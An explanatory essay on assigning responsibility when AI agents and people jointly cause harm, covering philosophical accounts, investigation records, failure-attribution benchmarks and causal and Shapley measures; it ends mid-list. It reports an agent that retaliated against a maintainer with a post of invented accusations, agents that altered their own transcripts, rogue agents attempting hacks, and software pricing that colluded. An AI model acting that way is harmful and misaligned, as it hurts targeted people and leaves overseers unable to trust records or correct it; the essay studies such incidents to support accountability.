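# Assigning responsibility when harm comes from many interacting AI agents and people

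## What it means to be responsible for a harm with many contributors

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Companies and individuals use agents to buy, sell, book and negotiate, and these agents increasingly deal with one another. Together with the people behind them, they can cause a harm that nobody intended and that no single action explains. Political theorists, courts and commissions of inquiry struggled with the question of who is responsible for such harms before AI agents existed, when they examined the failures of governments, banks and oil companies.

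An invented case, the shortage example, shows the difficulty. A distributor holds 180 units of a drug, and a clinic needs 80 of them. Before the clinic orders, the purchasing agents of five hospitals each order 30 units, following a sensible rule for keeping enough in stock. That leaves 30 units, and some of the clinic's patients go untreated. No order was wrong, since each hospital had a use for the drug and each agent did what its hospital wanted. Cancelling any one order would not have prevented the shortage, because only 60 units would have been left for the clinic.

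### The parties behind an agent

Each of the five agents has several parties behind it. The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the system the agent runs on. The operator, here the hospital, runs the agent and gives it its goals and permissions. EU law calls a professional operator a deployer. The user gives the agent particular tasks, as when a pharmacist tells it which drugs to keep in stock. Someone who has a personal assistant on their phone may be both operator and user.

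Two more parties are easy to overlook because they never instruct the agent. A tool provider supplies something the agent uses to get information or to act, such as a feed of current stock levels or a payment service. A platform is where agents interact, in this case the ordering site the distributor sells through. The hospitals might all have bought their agents from one developer, and they all order through one platform, so a party that placed no order may still have contributed to all five.

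Most of these parties are organisations made up of many people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests naming the institution first when it is unclear which individual took a decision. That is a reasonable way to begin an inquiry, but it leaves open whether a company itself can be at fault.

### How interaction produces harm

The shortage is a case of congestion, in which many parties each take a reasonable amount from a limited supply. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A person doing this by phone would soon get tired of it. They point out that many arrangements work only because people are few and slow, and that agents remove that limit. They also describe experiments by Piatti and colleagues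 in which language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

Feedback loops arise when agents react to one another's reactions. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at about $24 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Although the crash was famous and well recorded, early accounts of it treated the trading algorithms as central and had to be corrected. Later studies, Hammond and colleagues note, concluded that the algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

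Agents can also share errors. Many agents are built on a small number of large models, and a defect in one model can appear in all the agents built on it at once. If the five hospitals' agents used the same model and it misread a pack size, five seemingly independent buyers would make the same mistake on the same morning.

Collusion is cooperation between parties who ought to compete, and software can learn to collude without anyone intending it. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across non-monopoly markets, in a study summarised by Hammond and colleagues.

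Chains of delegation pass both work and mistakes from one agent to the next. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents producing a financial report: one searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and a coordinating agent writes the summary. A wrong revenue figure would reach the reader under the coordinator's name. Small losses of accuracy also add up along such a chain. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions about them that it answered correctly fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

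An investigator has to look for different things depending on the mechanism. A shared error or a corrupted chain involves a mistake, and usually someone who could have caught it. Collusion has beneficiaries. Congestion may involve neither a mistake nor a beneficiary, which is why the shortage example is hard: the five orders were each correct but together caused harm.

### Five kinds of responsibility

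Someone who says "the hospitals are responsible" could mean several things. Porter and colleagues separate four senses, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causing something, having a role with duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For harms with many contributors, it also helps to distinguish accountability from blame. In the shortage example, with a few added facts, each of these could fall on a different party.

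| Kind | Meaning | Where it might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | The party's conduct helped to bring the harm about | The five hospitals, whose orders used up the stock |
| Blame | The party deserves criticism for falling short of a standard | An engineer at the developer who knew that the ordering rule ignored scarcity and kept quiet |
| Accountability | The party must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | A health minister, who has to answer parliament's questions about drug supply |
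| Liability | The party has a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, with or without fault | The distributor, if its contract promised the clinic 80 units |
| Forward-looking duty | The party must see to it that something happens, or does not happen, in future | The platform, which alone sees all the orders as they arrive |

Causal contribution is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues ask only whether a party was *a* cause, and they recommend a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each hospital's order passes, because any four of the orders are enough for a shortage and three are not. Passing the test settles very little about blame, although people often hear "cause" as blame. NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word because of its association with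 blame and liability.

A person can contribute to a harm without being to blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome that gives the person some control over it, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a duty or of a general standard of care for others. The hospitals controlled their own orders and could have ordered less. But none of them knew what the other four were doing, and it is far from obvious that any standard required them to find out.

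Legal liability can require less than blame does, or something different. In negligence, the main route to compensation in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Hammond and colleagues observe that perhaps neither the developer nor the user of an agent is liable if neither intended the harm or ought reasonably to have expected it. Contractual liability and strict product liability can apply without fault, so a distributor that promised 80 units and failed to deliver them may have to pay even if its staff were blameless.

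More people can be accountable for a harm than are liable for it. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argued that once a liable party is found, everyone else tends to be excused, even though everyone connected with the outcome can be answerable for it. The search for a liable party can also end with the wrong person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues write that the safety driver had been negligent, yet she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the crumple zone of a car, the nearest human absorbs the impact of a wider failure. In the shortage example, that person would probably be the pharmacist.

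A forward-looking duty does not depend on earlier wrongdoing. The platform in the table has one because it is well placed to act, even though it may have done nothing wrong in this shortage. If it then neglects its duty to hold stock back for urgent cases, people will have grounds to blame it in the next shortage that they did not have in this one.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Two ideas dominate the discussion of why responsibility is hard to assign in such cases, and writers on AI often run them together.

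The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it becomes difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. A later version of the essay, *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), contains the phrase others usually quote, that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result.

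Thompson criticised two habitual answers, blaming those at the top and blaming the collective, but he did not conclude that nobody is responsible. He explained the problems with both answers in a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014). A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for others who are responsible often stops there. Holding only the organisation responsible either blames all its members equally or excuses them all, whatever each one did. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, so much of the work consists of examining excuses. He also conceded that after investigators have given everyone their due share of blame, the harm may still be larger than all the shares together.

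The other idea, from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from a single machine. Matthias argued that a manufacturer ordinarily transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the consequences, but responsibility returns to the manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

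A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Nobody has enough control over the machine's behaviour to be justly held responsible for it, and Matthias called such cases the responsibility gap.

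The responsibility gap is narrower than its name suggests. Matthias allowed in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without proper warning of the dangers. So the gap concerns responsibility for the particular incident, and someone can still be responsible for the decision to put an unpredictable machine into a building.

Thompson's problem comes from having too many contributors, whether or not machines are involved. Five clerks ordering by telephone could have caused the same shortage. Matthias's problem comes from having too little control and foresight, and it can arise with a single lift. The shortage example as it stands belongs mostly to Thompson, because the ordering rule is fixed and each hospital could predict its own agent's orders, but not those of the other four. On Matthias's account of ordinary machines, each hospital is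 responsible for its own agent's order, which is little help when that order was harmless by itself. If the agents instead learned that stock tends to run out and began to order earlier and in larger amounts, no hospital could foresee what even its own agent would do, and both problems would arise together.

Porter and colleagues write that responsibility for a harm must trace back to people and institutions unless it can simply disappear. But whether it can disappear is the point in dispute. Matthias thought that sometimes nobody is responsible, even with older machines. For example, if a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

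### Whether the agents themselves can be to blame

Most philosophers reject blaming the software as a way to close the gap, at least for present systems, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2023). Some hold that computers lack mental states or do not understand the meaning of what they process. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro argue that a thing that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that engineering and programming produce a machine's capacities and so undermine the autonomy that moral agency requires. Porter and colleagues object that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. They add that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so the agents cannot owe damages either.

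Some of these reasons may weaken as machines improve, because they rest on an ability that machines lack. Daniel Dennett dissented on this basis in 1997, when he suggested that a computer could be morally responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires. He thought the machines of the time lacked this ability but later ones might well acquire it. John Sullins went further in 2006 and counted even modest robots as moral agents "of a sort" when they work without direct control, appear to act on intentions and fill a role that carries responsibilities. The argument from punishment is harder to overcome through engineering, because better reasoning does not by itself give a machine anything to lose.

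In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders took a middle position, proposing that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, much as people correct a dog that damages property without thinking it morally responsible. On their view, people can modify or delete a badly behaved program without first finding a guilty human. (Accountability in the table requires more, namely a party that can explain itself.) Deborah Johnson objected that treating programs as independent moral agents draws attention away from the people who design, deploy and use them. The shortage example supports her objection. If the hospitals deleted all five agents and installed new ones with the same ordering rule, the clinic would go short again the following month.

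## Finding out what happened and who was involved

If the hospitals deleted their five agents, they might also delete the evidence of why the clinic ran short. The clinic knows only that the distributor ran out. Before anyone can judge a hospital, a developer or the platform, an investigator has to put the events in order and connect each agent to the person or organisation behind it.

### The records an investigator needs

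Each kind of record answers a different question, and a gap in one is hard to fill from the others.

| Record | Question it answers | In the shortage example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents, and from people to agents | What did each agent know, and what had anyone asked it to do? | Did any agent learn of the other hospitals' orders? |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What did the agent do, and what information did it get back? | What stock level did each agent see before it ordered? |
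| Permissions | What could the agent do without asking, and who allowed it? | Could an agent order any amount? |
| Model version and instructions at the time | Which system acted, and would others like it do the same? | Did the five agents share a model or an ordering rule? |
| Human approvals | Did a person see the action before it took effect? | Did a pharmacist confirm the 30 units, or only receive the invoice? |
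| Operator identity | Who has to answer for the agent? | Which hospital stands behind each account on the platform? |

An investigator needs to know what the agent received as well as what it did. An order for 30 units looks the same whether the agent read the correct stock level or a false one, but a false figure points to the tool provider. Operators also rewrite instructions and developers update models, so a copy of the agent's configuration made a week after the incident may describe a different agent.

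An account name on a platform identifies only the account. The investigator still has to find the software that controls the account, and then the person who runs that software. A case from February 2026 shows how much an investigator can learn from public evidence.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. The volunteers who maintain it accept new code only if a human who understands the change vouches for it. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, therefore closed a submission from "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the agent then researched his past contributions and personal information, and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

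The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. No company operates these agents centrally, so Shambaugh could not ask one to identify this agent's owner or switch the agent off.

Shambaugh had the public activity log from GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. Using a method sent to him by a reader, Robert Lehmann, he found that the agent's account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is better evidence that software was running than that nobody was instructing it, because an operator could have sent a single message at any point in those hours. Analyzing the activity by time of day helped less because the agent was often replying to other people, so its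 activity followed theirs.

Shambaugh also appealed to the agent's owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished. He asked them to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A matching key would prove that the sender controlled the account, but it would not reveal their name.

Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. Shambaugh reports that the operator called the project a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, separate from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually told it to respond without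 consulting them. After the backlash, they told it to act more professionally but left it running.

The operator also released the agent's "soul document", a text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when people or other AIs tried to intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. An OpenClaw agent can edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down was added. A single copy of the file therefore cannot show whether a person or the agent wrote the instruction that most plausibly led to the attack. A version history, which Shambaugh had requested, might have shown this.

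He put the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, because long, researched posts had appeared quickly, the agent had later apologised and no further attacks had followed. He gave 20% to the possibility that the operator had ordered or approved the post, because the operator was anonymous, had waited six days and could have made up the whole account. He gave the remaining 5% to the possibility that a human had posed as an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, but he set out the evidence on each side.

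The public record established which account published the attack and when, and that someone able to post on the agent's website claimed to run the agent. It did not establish that person's name, their private messages to the agent, the history of the soul document or which model wrote the post. The exact story matters a great deal for assigning responsibility, because ordering an attack is a different wrong from failing to supervise an agent. Shambaugh argued that it hardly matters to the public, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce either way.

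A second falsehood in the same affair was much easier to trace. The news site Ars Technica published a story about it that included quotations Shambaugh never said or wrote. Shambaugh guessed that an AI had invented them, and the site soon admitted it. Its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew which organisation to complain to, and it had a reputation to protect.

### Finding the agent and step that failed

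Outsiders could not read the Rathbun agent's full log. A company that runs a team of agents has the log but may find it too long to check by hand. Researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying from the log of a run which agent and which step caused a multi-agent system to fail.

The usual definition of the task comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* of a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed with that action corrected, everything before it unchanged, and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. If a run contains several decisive errors, the answer is the agent and step (*i*, *t*) of the earliest one.

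Agent accuracy is the percentage of failed runs for which a method names the same agent as the human experts did. Step accuracy is the percentage for which it names the same step, which is usually harder because one agent may act many times in a run.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. One of the systems, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five specialised agents; an algorithm assembled the other teams. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They had doubts about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the same agents and steps. The models read each log whole, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error.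 The best results were 53.5% accuracy for agents and 14.2% for steps. On Magentic-One's failures, no method identified more than 8.77% of the steps, and some did worse than random guessing.

The logs were part of the problem because they recorded what the agents produced but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems, one of them a single coding agent with several components. Software placed between the agents and their models captured every request, response and tool result.

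A model that could search these complete records identified the correct agent in 65.9% of cases and the correct step in 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues withheld the inputs and the description of the system, the same method's accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Re-running the system from a suspected step, to test whether a change there would have prevented the failure, raised step accuracy to 33.3% but barely improved agent accuracy. In all these tests, the model was given the correct answer to the original question. Without that answer, step accuracy was only 27.6%, even with re-runs.

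The same wrong figure may also appear at five steps in a log when only one agent introduced it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team looking for the two US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. The paper's method, also called BLADE, first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks up to two of those handoffs per step for misread sources, unverified claims and errors that an agent merely passed on. Finally, it chooses the decisive step from the whole run, using the results of the checks as evidence.

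Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs without giving it the correct answers. The runs were the 184 from Who&When and 1,044 from a successor, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted the errors.

| Test | Failures | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 results (Zhang and colleagues) | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, full record and re-runs, correct answer known (Chen and colleagues) | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
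| BLADE on Who&When, Magentic-One (Guo and colleagues) | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE on Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE on Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| BLADE on Who&When Pro, debating agents (DyLAN) | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| BLADE on Who&When Pro, agents in a pipeline (MetaGPT) | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The 80.9% is a poor guide to a real inquiry, because BLADE found only 31.0% of the steps on the same Magentic-One system when the failures were natural. Planted errors are probably easier to find because the rest of the run is sound. Step accuracy also fell to 56.1% in planted Magentic-One runs with more than seven agent steps.

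Better models also account for much of the progress since 2025. The model inside BLADE, given only the whole log and no handoff checks, found 24.1% of the steps in the Magentic-One part of Who&When and 50.0% in the other part. Adding handoff checks to a map of dependencies improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. They are cheap, though. Guo and colleagues estimate a model cost of about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs, so even a method that is often wrong can give a human investigator a place to start reading.

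### When experts name different agents

All these scores treat the experts' label as the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) disputes that a failure must have only one right answer. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 logs from 121 system configurations, built on the same two designs and sets of questions as Who&When. Three experts independently marked whether each step was a cause of failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done instead. Nobody asked them to agree, and they differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

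The experts often disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. One expects a team to search the web first and faults its decision to write a program, while another thinks a program was a reasonable way to begin and looks for the failure in a later step. MP-Bench keeps both answers with their reasons and ranks each step by the share of experts who marked it, so a step that all three marked gets the highest priority for repair.

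When In and colleagues asked models the same question several times, the models gave a range of answers close to the experts' own. They conclude that earlier tests made models look weak by accepting only one answer. That can explain only part of the weakness, because accuracy also fell sharply when Chen and colleagues kept the labels fixed and took away information.

Even when experts disagree, some answers can still be better than others, because an expert can miss something. Experts also often agree, and more readily on which agent failed than on the step at which it failed. Before any discussion, the experts who labelled TraceElephant reached an agreement score of 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

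The benchmarks differ on which agent to name. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues' rule treats the invention as the decisive error, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues choose the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker failed. Either choice could help an engineer repair the system. But an inquiry that names a single responsible agent has also chosen a standard of correct conduct, and it should publish that standard along with the name.

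### What better tools could and could not fix

Several of the obstacles are practical. Operators can log what agents receive as well as what they produce, and keep every version of an agent's instructions. Models will get better at reading long logs, and investigators can use re-runs to test suspicions that they can't settle by reading the logs. A complete log from the Rathbun operator's machine would probably have shown whether anyone ordered the attack.

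The person under suspicion would have held that log, however, and no method of analysis can recover what an operator never recorded or has deleted. Agents may also tamper with records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had to work with incomplete data, some transcripts that agents had altered, and AI analysts that were often unreliable, and the developer was entitled to redact non-public information. Protected storage would help with altered transcripts, but getting a company to open its records to outsiders is not a technical problem.

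Failure attribution methods are also designed to find a mistake, and the shortage example contains none. Suppose the hospitals ordered one after another, and an analyst treats each order as a mistake anyway. The clinic gets its 80 units as long as the hospitals take no more than 100 in total. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the first hospital is responsible because correcting its order and everything after it prevents the shortage, even though it took only 30 of the 180 units available. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, which was the fourth order, because it brought the total to 120. The two rules identify different hospitals from the same perfect log, although those hospitals differ only in when they ordered. Measuring each hospital's share of the harm requires a different kind of calculation.

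Correctly attributing a failure to an agent can show a company which agent to repair, but not whether the developer should have tested that agent better or the operator should have given it fewer permissions.

### When no one holds the whole record

In each of these benchmarks, the researchers had a log of the entire run. Chen and colleagues could number every step in a single sequence because all the traffic passed through their software. Agents that belong to different companies have no shared software that carries all their traffic. Even the records of a single agent, Rathbun, were split among its operator, several model providers and GitHub.

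In the shortage example, the platform has the times and sizes of the five orders but not the reasons for them. Each hospital has the instructions and approvals for its own agent. If the agents came from one developer, only that developer may know that all five used the same version of the ordering rule. Nobody has a reason to combine this information until the clinic complains, and by then some of the logs may be gone.

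To connect the records, an investigator would need an identifier for each order that appears in both the hospital's log and the platform's, clocks that agree closely enough to show which order came first, and a verified operator for each account. The companies would also have to keep their records long enough and hand them to someone they do not control. They may well refuse, since the records contain trade secrets and patient data and could be used against them. Courts can compel disclosure in some cases, but a claimant first has to know whose records to ask for.

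Outsiders without access to private logs have to identify agents by comparing their activity with that of known agents. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, studied traces that agents had left on a public web-scanning service. They linked some of the activity to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They also warned that the public traces were incomplete. The link to a company depended on OpenAI's confirmation, which investigators cannot count on getting in other cases. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public list kept by the research organisation where several of these researchers work, includes an October 2026 case in which agents appear to have searched historical newspapers through the same service, and it lists the model and operator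 as unknown.

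## Measuring how much each party contributed

Even if an investigator combines the hospitals' logs with the platform's and knows who ordered what, when and why, the clinic can still ask how much each hospital contributed to the shortage. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have developed ways to answer this question, but their answers differ even when they agree on all the facts.

### Deciding who was a cause

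The usual starting point is the but-for test, which says that an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the shortage example, no order passes this test, because the clinic goes short when orders exceed 100 units and cancelling any one of the five still leaves 120. Taken literally, the test implies that no hospital's order caused the shortage, even though the orders together did. It fails because there were more orders than the harm required, so each hospital can argue that the other four orders would have caused the shortage anyway.

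Porter and colleagues recommend a test that handles this case. Lawyers call it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts all five hospitals as causes because each order belongs to a set of four that was just enough to cause a shortage.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014) objects that the test never defines "sufficient". He uses an example from Richard Wright, the legal scholar who developed the test in most detail. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, so the test would count Claire as a cause even though the shot killed Pamela. Wright answers that Pamela must also have been alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that nothing in the test requires this condition, and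 that once people start adding conditions (she had no immunity, nobody gave her an antidote), it is unclear where they should stop.

His own solution is to first write down a causal model, which lists the variables, the values each could take, and equations for how each depends on the others. Whether an act counts as a cause then depends on the model, and people who disagree can argue about which model describes the world better.

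Whether one party counts as a cause can depend solely on which values the model allows for another party's action. In another of Wright's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and a second discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only discharge 15 units or nothing, Halpern finds that the second is not a cause, because its 13 units make no difference in either case. If the first could have discharged 4 units instead, the second becomes a cause, because its 13 units would then have raised the total above 14.

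### How close each party came to being decisive

Both tests give only a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern observe that someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election seems less responsible than someone who votes for the winner of a 6–5 election. They define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's own act decisive. A party that is not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of the six voters gets 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides first, so *k* is 5 and each voter gets 1/6.

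For each of the five hospitals, *k* is 1. Cancelling one other order brings the total to 120, and cancelling the hospital's own order then brings it down to 90, which saves the clinic. Each hospital therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

If one hospital instead orders 60 units and three others order 30 each, the total is again 150. Without the large order it would be 90, so that order is decisive and its hospital gets 1. Each smaller order still becomes decisive only after one other change, so the hospital that placed it gets 1/2.

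These numbers add up to 2½ in both versions, not 1, so nobody could use them as they stand to divide a bill. They can also be insensitive to the size of a party's contribution. Suppose one hospital ordered 149 units, another ordered one, and the first could have ordered any amount. If the first had ordered 100, the second hospital's single unit would have been decisive, so the second hospital gets 1/2. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and considers alternatives, such as giving the parties weights or counting how many different changes would make an act decisive. He also cites psychological experiments in which people judged responsibility in roughly this way, though later work suggested that people also consider how many ways a situation could arise in which the act matters.

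### Allowing for what a party knew

A degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew before it acted. To calculate it, they multiply the probability of each situation the party thought possible by the party's degree of responsibility in that situation, then add the results.

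Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a hospital in the original shortage thought there was a one in ten chance that all four others would order that morning, and otherwise expected at most two of them to order. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its degree of blame is 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20. If the platform had displayed the other four orders and the hospital had read them, its degree of blame would be 1/2.

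Blame is harder to measure when a hospital could have checked for a problem but didn't. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he knew, but high given what he should have known, since the danger was well documented and he could have checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either state of knowledge, and a lawyer has to persuade the court to use one or the other. AI agents also make it unclear whose knowledge counts, because an agent may have read a stock warning that no one at the hospital saw.

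Chockler and Halpern use "blame" in a narrower sense than in ordinary speech. They deliberately leave out a person's intentions and available alternatives, though they say that both seem necessary for moral questions.

### Dividing the whole harm

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, does divide a total into shares. Imagine the parties joining one at a time in a random order. Each party's share is the amount by which the harm grows when it joins, averaged over all the possible orders. For party *i* among *n* parties, the formula is:

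φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parties in the group. The term *v*(*S*) is the harm the group would cause by itself, which in the shortage example is 1 if the group's orders exceed 100 units and 0 otherwise. The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

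With five orders of 30 units, a hospital makes the difference only when exactly three others have joined before it. There are four such groups of three, each with a weight of 3! × 1!/5!, or 1/20, so the hospital's share is 1/5. In the version with a 60-unit order, the 60-unit order makes the difference when it comes third or fourth, which is half the time. A 30-unit order makes the difference only when it comes third and the 60-unit order is one of the two before it, which happens one time in six.

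| Measure | Question it answers | Five orders of 30 | One order of 60, three of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Would this party alone have prevented the harm by not acting? | No hospital | Only the hospital that ordered 60 |
| NESS | Did the party's act complete some set of events that was enough for the harm? | All five | All four |
| Chockler–Halpern | How many other things would have to change before the party's act was decisive? | 1/2 each | 1 for the large order, 1/2 for each of the others |
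| Shapley | What share of the whole harm does the party get, averaged over every order of joining? | 1/5 each | 1/2 for the large order, 1/6 for each of the others |

The failure attribution rules discussed earlier select the first or the fourth hospital to order. The Shapley value also gives weight to being fourth, but it averages over every possible sequence, so each hospital is fourth equally often. That seems fairer when the timing was accidental, but less obviously so if the fourth hospital could see that its order would push the total over the limit.

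### Applying the measures to AI agents

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies these ideas to agents with software that goes back to one step of a run, lets the model choose again, and records how often the run still ends badly. It needs many reruns because a language model may choose differently each time. Testing one step at a time misleads when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. Each mistake seems fully responsible if the other stays in place, but can seem irrelevant if the other step is rerun as well. Shapley values recovered a nearly even split between the two mistakes, 0.44 and 0.45, in a small artificial model where Shah knew the right answer. Shah has not validated the method on failures of real agents.

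Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measured how often such combinations matter in a simulated payment system, where messages between a bank, a payment processor and a company's accounts could arrive late, twice or not at all. The programs handling the payments followed fixed rules and used no language model, so Sharma could repeat each episode exactly with one message repaired. In 27.8% of the episodes with losses from faulty messages, the effects of repairing each message separately did not add up to the loss. In 5.6%, repairing any one message appeared to make no difference, although the faults together had cost money, as in the five-hospital shortage. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, so they may differ in real payment systems.

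An operator who only wants to prevent a repeat can use a method that needs less computation than the Shapley value. Sharma searched for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss. The search took an average of 2.3 reruns per episode, against 280.1 for Shapley values, and the repairs recovered the whole loss. In the shortage example, the smallest repair is to cancel any two orders. The calculation gives no reason to choose one of the ten possible pairs over another, so although it is useful for planning a repair, it is a poor way to decide whom to hold responsible.

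### Which kinds of fairness are compatible

Agents usually make a series of decisions, each affecting the choices the others face next. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied teams of agents that share a goal. They define a team's inefficiency as the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the result of its members' behaviour, and ask how to divide that gap among the members.

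They list properties that a fair division should have, and prove that no method can have all of the following four:

- The blame adds up to the whole gap.
- Agents that contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- An agent that contributes nothing to it gets none.
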